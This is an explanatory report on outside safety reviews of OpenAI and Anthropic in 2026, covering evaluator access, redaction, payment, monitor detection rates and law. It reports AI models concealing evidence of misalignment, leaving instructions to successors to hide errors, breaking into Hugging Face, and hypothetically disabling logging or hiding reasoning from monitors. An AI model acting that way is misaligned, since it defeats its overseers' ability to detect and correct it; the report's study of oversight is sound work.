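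In some of the incidents, the model tried to tell another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported such behaviour, because this suggested that the company would also notice more serious tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. But catching overt misconduct is only modest evidence that a company would catch misconduct that a model carefully hides. METR warned that if later models seemed to misbehave much less, they might just have learned to evade detection. It thought an ordinary pre-release test could not rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to internal systems.

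OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post before publication. The two organisations had an informal understanding that OpenAI was checking only for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI still had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the assessment as robust formal oversight.

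Outside evaluators got more access to OpenAI after its models broke into Hugging Face in July. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated on site, at first for two days and eventually for six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Access to a huge set of records is less useful when reviewers have only a few days to examine them.

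### A safety case before training continues

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls that an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubted that safety cases for AI could yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

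OpenAI's proposal would require a developer to justify continuing to train a model while the developer can still stop and correct a fault. A developer that writes its safety case just before release has already trained the model and may have used it for months on internal research.

OpenAI recommended safeguards in three areas, which The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes:

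- **Alignment training.** Developers should avoid rewarding models for exploiting flaws in their tasks, and should penalise attempts to do so. They should track how often models recognise tests and set limits that would block further progress. Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to disguise it.
- **Containment.** Developers should repeatedly red-team the isolated environments in which models train, along with every service a model could reach from them.
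- **Monitoring.** A live monitor should alert someone on call and automatically pause a run before it causes harm. Developers should also store records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter.

These guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside the company or by the public. They therefore leave out much of what a self-improvement safety case has to address. A model writes training code for its successor during internal use, when it has access to real tools and employees' work.

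By November, OpenAI was describing a broader system, with one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review the company's determinations, with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee of the board of its parent, the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI describes outside assessments as a complement to its safety cases and does not require an outsider's approval to continue a run.

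### The agreements of November 2026

In 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had described third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models that confirm the company's safety claims or add evidence about them. On November 16, 2026, the company announced agreements that would also let outsiders examine how it trains and monitors its models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors:

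- **Apollo Research** will send six people to work inside OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control mechanisms, or those of their successors.
- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed. It can question versions of the model saved during training (checkpoints) and read records of training, tests and monitoring. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities. The two organisations have preliminarily agreed on a separate assessment of OpenAI's monitors but have not settled its scope.
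- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests over six weeks, starting in early December. Its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read their raw reasoning, selected tests, many past transcripts and safety case documentation.
- **Goodfire**, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor training runs and correct undesired behaviour. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some.

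Goodfire's task is closer to joint engineering than to review, and thezvi compared it to contract work for OpenAI. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, it is mostly supplementation rather than an independent check on OpenAI's safety cases.

The other three assessments each test part of a safety argument. For example, if Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests rarely cover deception, a model's good scores on those tests will be weaker evidence in any safety case that cites them. None of the assessors has the task of judging a complete OpenAI safety case in the way that METR judged Anthropic's reports.

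Transluce and OpenAI also intend to hold a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027. Transluce would then learn how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether to release a model. This matters because even a good test offers no protection if a bad result doesn't affect that decision.

### Apollo's four claims

In September, Apollo Research had proposed that embedded evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims made by developers, which its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) presents as a minimal starting point. One advantage over an open-ended visit is that the evaluators and the company know beforehand which claims will be assessed. In the OpenAI pilot, Apollo will assess four claims. The examples below of what would count against each claim are illustrations, not tests that Apollo has announced.

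*Training did not incentivise subversion.* Reinforcement learning encourages whatever behaviour earns a high score, whether or not the developer wanted it. Suppose a model switches off a logging tool to finish a coding task sooner, and the grader gives it full marks. One such incident would be a warning, but if attempts like that regularly score higher than honest ones, training has created an incentive to weaken oversight, which contradicts the claim.

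According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo can look for such patterns in the relevant code and datasets, and in training results that include the rewards and any available reasoning. It can also question checkpoints to see whether a tendency grew during training. But harmful rewards may be rare. If one training episode in 10,000 rewarded subversion, a run of ten million episodes would contain about 1,000 such episodes, but a random sample of 1,000 episodes would have about a 90% chance of containing none. Apollo therefore needs to be able to search the records as well as sample them.

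According to UA.News, OpenAI has said that during an earlier training run GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. A reviewer who sees such a finding should check what score the model received, though the finding does not prove that the reward caused the behaviour.

*Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not elicit subversion.* A repeatable case of a model tampering with its successor's training data without being told to would refute this claim. Tampering only when told to would show that the model is able to do it, but not that it is inclined to. A result like Claude Mythos Preview's would be harder to classify, because in the UK AI Security Institute's tests it sometimes continued sabotage but never started it. A similar result at OpenAI should probably count against the claim, since the claim is that strong tests do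 not *elicit* subversion.

Apollo could also find the claim unsupported without seeing any subversion, if the tests were weak or the models recognised them as tests. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) notes that earlier joint work by Apollo and OpenAI showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. Transluce's review of the tests will also help assess whether they can support the claim.

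One confirmed attempt would disprove the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, but no number of clean records can fully prove it. Apollo will have access to OpenAI's monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged. An absence of alerts is informative only if the monitors work well. If a model made five attempts and a monitor had a 20% chance of catching each one, the chance of no alerts would be 33%. If the monitor had an 80% chance of catching each one, the chance of no alerts would be 0.03%.

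OpenAI distinguishes internal use from research, the stage that includes training and testing, so misconduct during a test might fall outside the claim. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November and called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Apollo has access only to agreed models and periods, so it could truthfully report finding no attempts at subversion within its scope even if some of those incidents were such attempts by other models or at other times.

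*Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.* The clearest evidence against this claim would be a model that carried out a subversive plan while its written reasoning looked innocent. A monitor that missed openly suspicious reasoning would also be a problem, but OpenAI could fix that more easily. Apollo could test for both by getting a model to attempt subversion under controlled conditions and counting how often the monitor flagged it.

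Training records are another source of evidence. If a grader penalised suspicious reasoning, the model may have learned to leave it out, as METR feared with Claude Opus 4. METR credited OpenAI with not training its models this way, and Apollo will have records of training interventions that might confirm or contradict that account.

As in Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4, much of the other evidence depends on models being unable to hide their reasoning. If they could hide it, Apollo's work on incentives would be weakened least, because the training records show which actions earned rewards even when the reasoning is misleading.

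### What the assessors may publish

Apollo plans two reports, one on training incentives and another on the remaining claims. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. OpenAI may also withhold material from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but not because it would look bad.

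The rules on conversations with staff are stricter. Apollo cannot publish anything based on what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor was switched off for a weekend, Apollo would have to find the gap in the monitoring records or ask OpenAI to attest to it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited Apollo's conclusions, but it could not publish the engineer's statement.

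An attestation rule makes sense because an employee may be mistaken, and because a formal statement commits the company to an answer that others may later prove false. METR's assurance checklist at Anthropic also sought formal answers, but in a form that employees could check. OpenAI's rule lets the company decide whether an employee's account becomes public, unless Apollo finds other evidence.

OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. The assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Employees therefore cannot confidentially correct the company's account through Apollo.

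In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce explains that it is not allowed to publish results about internal-only models. This restriction matters particularly for self-improvement because a developer may use those models to build its next ones, and the public has no other way to examine them. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings, so a serious problem with an internal model would at least reach a body that oversees the company.

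Transluce can also ask for more access during the pilot, and will report what it requested and whether OpenAI agreed. Readers can then judge the limits of the assessment even when they cannot see the missing evidence. If the two disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can take the matter to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee.

### The dispute over "employee-like access"

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on September 12 to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators and to give them "employee-like access". The November announcement instead linked the assessments to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which OpenAI had accepted independent assessment of its safety controls. thezvi thought the assessment agreements might satisfy the accord but clearly fell short of Altman's pledge, and took OpenAI's silence about the pledge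 as a sign that it was retreating.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. An evaluator who reads only formal documents might learn that a company requires someone to review every alert, but might need to see messages between staff to learn that the reviewers have fallen two weeks behind.

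OpenAI defended the arrangements. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on frontier assurances, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive models and tools its researchers use. A spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said that embedded evaluation had no established standards yet and that OpenAI expected to deepen these relationships over time. She also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

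These replies make a reasonable case for starting with a pilot, but they do not show that OpenAI has kept the pledge. Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was narrower than the one METR had proposed, which envisaged a broad survey of misalignment. METR's proposal, which Mother Jones quotes, was that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. (Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the critics' main points also appear in the assessors' own statements.)

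OpenAI could also draw on guidance from the research organisation GovAI, which had recommended in September that embedded assessments cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls and permissions around them, and model alignment. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* calls for continuous assessment, detailed reports at least every quarter and clear ways to escalate concerns. Transluce has a clear way to escalate concerns, but its six-week pilot and Apollo's four-month one are not continuous. None of the November assignments focuses on security controls and permissions.

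The narrow scope matters because failures can begin anywhere in development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier. Studying one training run is better than testing only the finished model, but the evaluator could still miss a failure in the next run or in how staff later use the model. thezvi's main objection was that no assessor would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

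### The dismissal of three safety researchers

In October, between Altman's pledge and the November agreements, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and a third safety researcher, all of whom had been closely involved with METR's Hugging Face investigation. Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, a weak source, describes Korbak as the technical contact for the outside evaluators.

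According to thezvi's summary of OpenAI's account, the company dismissed the three researchers for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. Balesni and Korbak linked their dismissal to their contact with evaluators. The accounts differ over whether the researchers broke legitimate rules or lost their jobs for helping an investigation. Outsiders cannot settle this without knowing what the researchers shared and what OpenAI had authorised.

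Balesni later wrote that in the week he left, he watched outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why these talks were necessary when Altman had already publicly promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. All three former employees saw the November terms as a retreat from that promise and warned that they would make it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wanted. Their criticism is worth taking seriously because they worked inside the company, though they are also in a dispute with it and so are not neutral.

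The dismissals, whatever their reason, could make the new assessments less informative. Staff who know that three colleagues lost their jobs over information-sharing may say less to an evaluator, even when OpenAI has approved the conversation. thezvi made a similar point about a chilling effect. The attestation rule could also discourage staff from talking, because asking OpenAI to confirm a remark may reveal who made it.

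### Apollo's complaint in December

By early December, Apollo was publicly objecting to the limits of its assignment. Alex Meinke, its head of research, said OpenAI had treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*. Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite result.

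If Meinke's description is right, Apollo may be able to comment usefully on the incentives in that part of training. It would have much less basis for saying whether OpenAI's models had attempted subversion during internal use, because that depends on what the models did after training, across many teams and tasks.

None of the assessors appears to have published findings from the pilots yet. If Transluce started on schedule, its six weeks will end in mid-January 2027.

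## Who chooses, pays and edits the reviewers

Apollo's December complaint about OpenAI concerned the terms of Apollo's work, not its findings. Such terms have varied widely between reviews, and they affect how much a reader can conclude from each one.

| Reviewer and subject | What the reviewer saw | Time | Who could redact | What came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's stress-testing team, Claude Opus 4 | Everything the report's authors saw | Not disclosed | Anthropic, as the employer | An internal review |
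| METR, Claude Opus 4 | Full draft, internal review, staff answers | About ten weeks | Anthropic redacted its own report; METR judged the cuts | A detailed review |
| METR, Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to over two dozen questions | About a month | As above | Two reviews |
| Barrett and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Published documents | Three months, one day a week | Nobody; Google could comment | A full paper |
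| METR, Anthropic's case on automated research | Survey details, internal review, staff answers | About seven weeks | Anthropic, which also had a veto and used neither power | Two versions of a review |
| METR, four developers | Internal models with raw reasoning, non-public facts | A one-month window | Each company, over its own facts | A public report; the company reports stayed private |
| UK AISI, Claude Opus 4.6 | An early version of the model and its written reasoning | Three working days | Not disclosed | A summary in Anthropic's system card |
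| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol | The model, its raw reasoning, OpenAI's answers | Not disclosed | OpenAI, which had to approve the text | A summary |
| METR, Anthropic's pace of progress | Internal data, about 15 interviews | Eleven weeks | Anthropic, over anything non-public | A report without most of the key evidence |
| Apollo Research, OpenAI | Agreed models, training and monitoring records | Four months | OpenAI, over confidential information | Nothing yet |

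Reviewers have sometimes had good access without heavy redaction. METR saw the full Claude Opus 4 report and Anthropic's answers about the model's training, and published a detailed critique. In November 2026 METR saw far more but could publish little of the evidence that had persuaded it. A staff survey contains few trade secrets, but competitors would want data on what makes training more efficient. As safety cases about self-improvement come to rely on such data, readers will be able to check less of the reasoning unless the terms change.

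The time reviewers had is harder to compare because team sizes differed. Barrett and colleagues' six reviewers spent roughly 78 working days in total, an average of under three weeks of full-time work each.

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in by METR and Redwood Research, two safety nonprofits, shows how much reviewers can miss when the length of their visit is fixed. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of three visits, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. Under the original two-day schedule, they would have based their conclusions on the incomplete set.

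OpenAI redacted non-public information from the resulting report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, though they said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They acknowledged that some of their drafting and redaction decisions reflected a worry that a harsh report might deter developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents. A developer can have this kind of influence without a contractual right to edit.

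### Anthropic's three tiers

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced three tiers of access for outside evaluators, which Reuters described the same week. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. Third-tier evaluators have similar publication rights and access close to an employee's.

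METR is the only evaluator so far in the third tier, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can also have METR remove these three categories, among other information, from its publications, according to UA.News.

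Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or practices, and it can require redactions only within narrowly defined categories. METR may publicly disagree with a redaction as long as it does not reveal the withheld material. Anthropic had more power over METR's spring review and over METR's study of the company's pace of progress. That study was heavily redacted and ended two weeks after the October announcement, but it was separate from the embedded programme, so its redactions do not show how the new rules work in practice.

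The exclusion of model architecture could matter for self-improvement safety cases. In its assessment of four developers, METR needed information about the models' design to conclude that the models still had to write down long chains of reasoning. If a later Claude model could do more of its reasoning internally, its architecture would be one of the first places to look for an explanation. Evaluators who could not see the architecture would have to rely on tests or on what Anthropic told them.

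The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers in such arrangements allow private interviews with staff and timely publication of assessments, and let evaluators be open about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic's terms for METR meet the last of these conditions fairly well. A guarantee of timely publication matters because delay can have the same effect as blocking publication. If a finding about an internal model appears only after the developer has used that model to build its successor, nobody can act on it in time.

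UA.News reports that Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. This is less restrictive than OpenAI's list of approved interviewees. But it does not itself guarantee privacy, and an engineer who wants to report that a manager ignored an alert would need to know who else might learn of the conversation.

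SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier. It has already published a pilot review of Anthropic's earlier risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights afterwards. Starting small with a new reviewer is sensible because either side may mishandle confidential material, but it also means SecureBio is criticising the company that will decide whether to expand its access and rights.

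Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, has a broader assignment that includes evaluating models, adversarial testing and assessing whether models behave as intended. Anthropic was also in talks with Hugging Face, and described its partnerships with organizations other than METR as early-stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

Anthropic compared the embedded programme to banking supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected, telling Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and rotate their staff. He expected the METR team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents. Krell has no evident inside knowledge of the arrangement, but the investigators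 at OpenAI had the same difficulty and had to hand much of their reading to AI agents. Bank examiners also have legal powers and answer to the state, whereas METR's access depends on an agreement with Anthropic.

### The argument over publication

Anthropic's terms followed several weeks of negotiation. In September, Amodei said external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Within days, OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as October 5 both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. One person said that by October 8 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

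Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. But it said it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models work and built a relationship with the company. OpenAI said it did not want the right to approve the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

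Anthropic's reply is consistent with the tiers it announced days later. Amodei's promise now holds for METR and would hold for anyone in the second tier, but SecureBio still needs permission to publish. OpenAI's reply is narrower than it may sound, because a company can remove the evidence behind a report's main conclusion without approving the whole report. Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the AI developer's consent. If such a contract defines "confidential" broadly enough, it can give the developer nearly as much control as a veto.

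The companies worried most that embedded evaluators might take proprietary information to rivals, according to Reuters' sources. The parties discussed having developers' employees watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

The worry is reasonable, because a handful of organisations now hold secrets from several competing developers, which makes them attractive targets for thieves. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's publicly accessible infrastructure. METR believed they obtained no sensitive information. Since February, METR has published an outline of its confidentiality rules, under which staff refer to non-public models by codenames such as "playful-panda" and only the researchers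 evaluating a model can see its output.

Some of the proposed precautions would weaken the evaluations. Few employees would speak frankly about their managers while a colleague watched. A rule that limited individual evaluators to one company at a time would do less harm, since an organisation could send different people to each company. If the rule applied to whole organisations, nobody could repeat METR's comparison of four developers, and every evaluator would depend on a single company for access. METR as an organisation was under no such ban, since it agreed to work with both Anthropic and OpenAI that autumn.

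It matters who decides what to redact, because the same fact may be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that this overlap can lead to disputes and redactions. For instance, a method that let AI agents design better training tasks with little human help would be valuable to competitors and also among the best evidence that a company was approaching automated research.

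In September, more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter setting out evaluators' minimum conditions: independent control of their findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation. Protection from retaliation became somewhat more urgent in October, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely with outside investigators. The circumstances of the dismissals remain disputed.

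### How a developer can influence its reviewers

Editing is the most visible way for a developer to influence a review, but the developer's influence begins when it writes the safety case. A reviewer who accepts the document's scope will mostly find faults within that scope, and can more easily miss risks the document never mentions. METR could criticise Anthropic for paying too little attention to acceleration short of full automation because Anthropic's report raised the subject. METR avoided this problem in its Frontier Risk Report by building its own argument.

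Developers also choose their reviewers. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have provided a partial check on this by requesting a review itself. thezvi (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not done so for the August report and urged it to do so next time. METR later reviewed two sections of that report, but by arrangement with Anthropic.

METR's list of its risk assessments shows how much the field relies on developers inviting reviewers. Of the 22 entries, METR labels 19 as partnerships with the companies. The other three had no company involvement, and all cover models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers whose models anyone can download. Outsiders can criticise a published argument about a closed model, as Barrett and colleagues did, but they cannot examine the developer's internal systems uninvited.

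In May, METR found that Anthropic's "very low" risk claim lacked support. Anthropic nevertheless opened its internal data to METR in August and gave it office space in October. This is evidence against the view that developers punish criticism by choosing gentler reviewers. It is weaker evidence of how a company would treat an obscure reviewer, because METR is well known and outsiders would notice if Anthropic stopped inviting it.

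The UK's AI Security Institute exposed misconduct by Claude Mythos 5 and then reportedly did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release in September. Anthropic may have withheld the model because of the institute's findings, but Reuters' *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* mentions another possible explanation. In October, the Trump administration lifted a block on American companies giving the institute early access to their models. If the block was already in force when Mythos 5.1 was released, the US government, rather than Anthropic, may have decided that the institute would not review it.

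An evaluator may become cautious in order to keep its access. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence and a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. METR's decisions in the Hugging Face report support her point. So does its practice in the Frontier Risk Report of sometimes leaving out unflattering claims that were not central to its conclusions.

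METR's confidentiality policy may add to the effect. Under it, staff are not supposed to comment on AI companies based on non-public information, and should support any comment with public evidence alone. They may say that a company's safety policy lacks a component METR recommends, but they may use only official communications to say that no company has anything close to a certain capability. The policy protects secrets, and METR would probably get less access without something like it. But it also prevents some of the people best able to correct a misleading public claim from doing so in their own name.

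Payment differs sharply between Anthropic's evaluators. METR runs on donations and takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to Scripps News. In August 2026, METR reported raising about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it could pay its staff even if it lost one company's goodwill. The companies could still withdraw the model access and free usage they give METR, though this would probably hurt it less than losing access to their internal data.

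Refusing payment also does not guarantee that a reviewer controls the text. METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement in September. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic could review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final version.

Anthropic will fund Accenture's evaluation work directly, whereas the nonprofits with which it is discussing pilots would use their own money. The two companies were already business partners. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint Accenture Anthropic Business Group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude (Anthropic, 2025). In their open letter, the evaluators argued that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the company it assesses. It is hard to see how Accenture could meet that condition.

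Accenture's partnership with Anthropic is probably a bigger problem than the fee. Companies routinely pay auditors to examine their accounts, and professional rules and legal liability give the auditors reasons to resist pressure. But Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt Claude, so if Faculty found a serious flaw in the model, the finding could hurt sales at both its parent, Accenture, and its client, Anthropic. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) notes that Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI days earlier. That makes Accenture less dependent on Anthropic, but it still benefits when businesses trust AI models in general.

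Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only "if people can trust what they report". Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, and a large firm can supply more staff than a small nonprofit. This doesn't show that Faculty's judgements will be biased, but readers will have more reason to want the underlying evidence when Faculty gives Anthropic a good verdict than when METR does. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that evaluators are expected to be independent, which includes taking no funding from the developer. If Anthropic applies this condition to every evaluator, its arrangement with Accenture violates it.

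Finally, a developer gains commercially from a reassuring review, since customers may buy more of its models and regulators may leave it alone. Anthropic and OpenAI have both been seeking valuations in the trillions of dollars ahead of possible stock market listings. But a high estimate of self-improvement can also help a developer. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before alarms people worried about loss of control, while an investor might see it as a lead over competitors. A company could therefore welcome an outside estimate of fast progress and still want to hide evidence that its safeguards are falling behind.

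### How much reassurance a clean review can give

An invented example shows how detection and publication combine. Suppose that 20 of every 100 safety cases contain a serious flaw, and that reviewers never report a flaw in a sound case. A review is "clean" if the public sees no serious flaw.

Suppose 20 of 100 safety cases are flawed. If reviewers detect 30% of the flawed cases, they find six and miss 14. The public then sees 94 clean reviews, of which 14, or 15%, are of flawed cases. If reviewers detect 80%, they find 16 and miss four, and the share falls to four in 84, or 5%. But if only half of those 16 findings reach the public, the other eight cases also appear clean, and the share rises to 12 in 92, or 13%.

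In general, let *p* be the chance of a serious flaw before the review, *d* the chance that reviewers detect it, and *q* the chance that a detected flaw becomes public. The chance that a flaw remains after a clean review is:

*p*(1 − *dq*) ÷ (1 − *pdq*)

The formula multiplies *d* by *q*, so if a developer doubles its reviewers' chance of finding a flaw but halves the chance that readers hear about it, its clean reviews are no more reassuring to the public. The extra access may still help the company's staff fix flaws that readers never learn about.

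Letting reviewers say publicly when a redaction affected their conclusions can restore much of the review's lost value. Suppose again that reviewers detect 80% of the flaws and that the developer redacts half of their findings. Suppose also that in 30% of the other cases the developer makes a redaction that prompts such a notice, but for innocent reasons. A clean review without a notice then leaves a 5% chance of a flaw, the same as with full publication. A clean review with a notice leaves about a 28% chance, which is higher than before the review. Readers would therefore know which cases to ask about, even without knowing what the flaw might be.

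A developer that controls publication can also gain by hiring several reviewers and releasing only the most favourable review. Suppose two reviewers each have an independent 80% chance of detecting a flaw. If both must publish, only 4% of flaws go unreported, and two clean reviews leave about a 1% chance of a flaw. If the developer may release only the more favourable review, 36% of flaws go unreported, and a clean published review leaves about an 8% chance of a flaw. This is worse than hiring one reviewer who is free to publish, who would miss 20% of flaws. Announcing every review when it begins would make it harder to hide unfavourable ones, and METR had an understanding with Anthropic to do this during its review of the case on automated research.

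Real reviews do not divide neatly into clean and flawed. In May, METR agreed that the risk was very low but rejected Anthropic's argument for that conclusion. The true detection rates are also unknown, so the numbers are useful mainly for seeing which terms a reader should ask about.

### What the law requires

Most arrangements for external review are voluntary. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who founded a nonprofit institute that calls for independent safety audits, told Fortune (2026) in January that nobody forces AI companies to work with outside experts and that the companies "kind of write their own rules."

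The European Union has gone somewhat further. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, calls for external evaluators to have "appropriate" access. But Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the code does not specify what counts as appropriate. They found that evaluators often have limited model access, information and time, and that there was no common framework for describing how much access they had. They proposed a taxonomy of access for tests of dangerous capabilities.

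The missing definition leaves much room for dispute. A developer might describe either three days with an early version of a model or eleven weeks with its training data as appropriate access. For a self-improvement safety case, monitoring logs and data on the company's own progress may matter more than the model. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters in October that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with risks from rogue AI systems. Whether it is sufficient for outside review will depend partly on how the EU interprets "appropriate".

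The White House accord of September 2026 commits its signatories to independent evaluation as one of four safety measures. The one-page document does not specify how those evaluations should work, who should choose the evaluators or what the evaluators may publish. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

The federal framework for testing frontier models is also voluntary. The White House had kept it unpublished, and on September 9 policy advocates urged the president to publish it and develop it openly (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

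Some researchers want obligations that companies cannot negotiate. In October, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, argued that voluntary commitments were not enough. They called for independent oversight of frontier models and for an international body to set containment standards and keep a registry of serious security incidents. Their proposal concerned models with advanced hacking abilities, but an incident registry would also help reviewers check a developer's claim that its internal agents had never tried to escape its controls.

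The FRONTIER Act, proposed in Congress, would have outside experts evaluate whether each AI company's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. A commentary in Fortune (2026) welcomed the bill because most of the expertise is now inside the companies that build the models, and the bill would create a market for independent verification that draws in engineers, auditors and eventually insurers. More reviewers would make it easier for a reviewer to refuse bad terms, and for a company to find one with no business ties to it. But if developers could still choose and pay their own reviewers, the reviewers would compete for their approval. A regulator could prevent this by assigning the reviewers itself, or by collecting a fee from every developer and paying the reviewers from a common fund.
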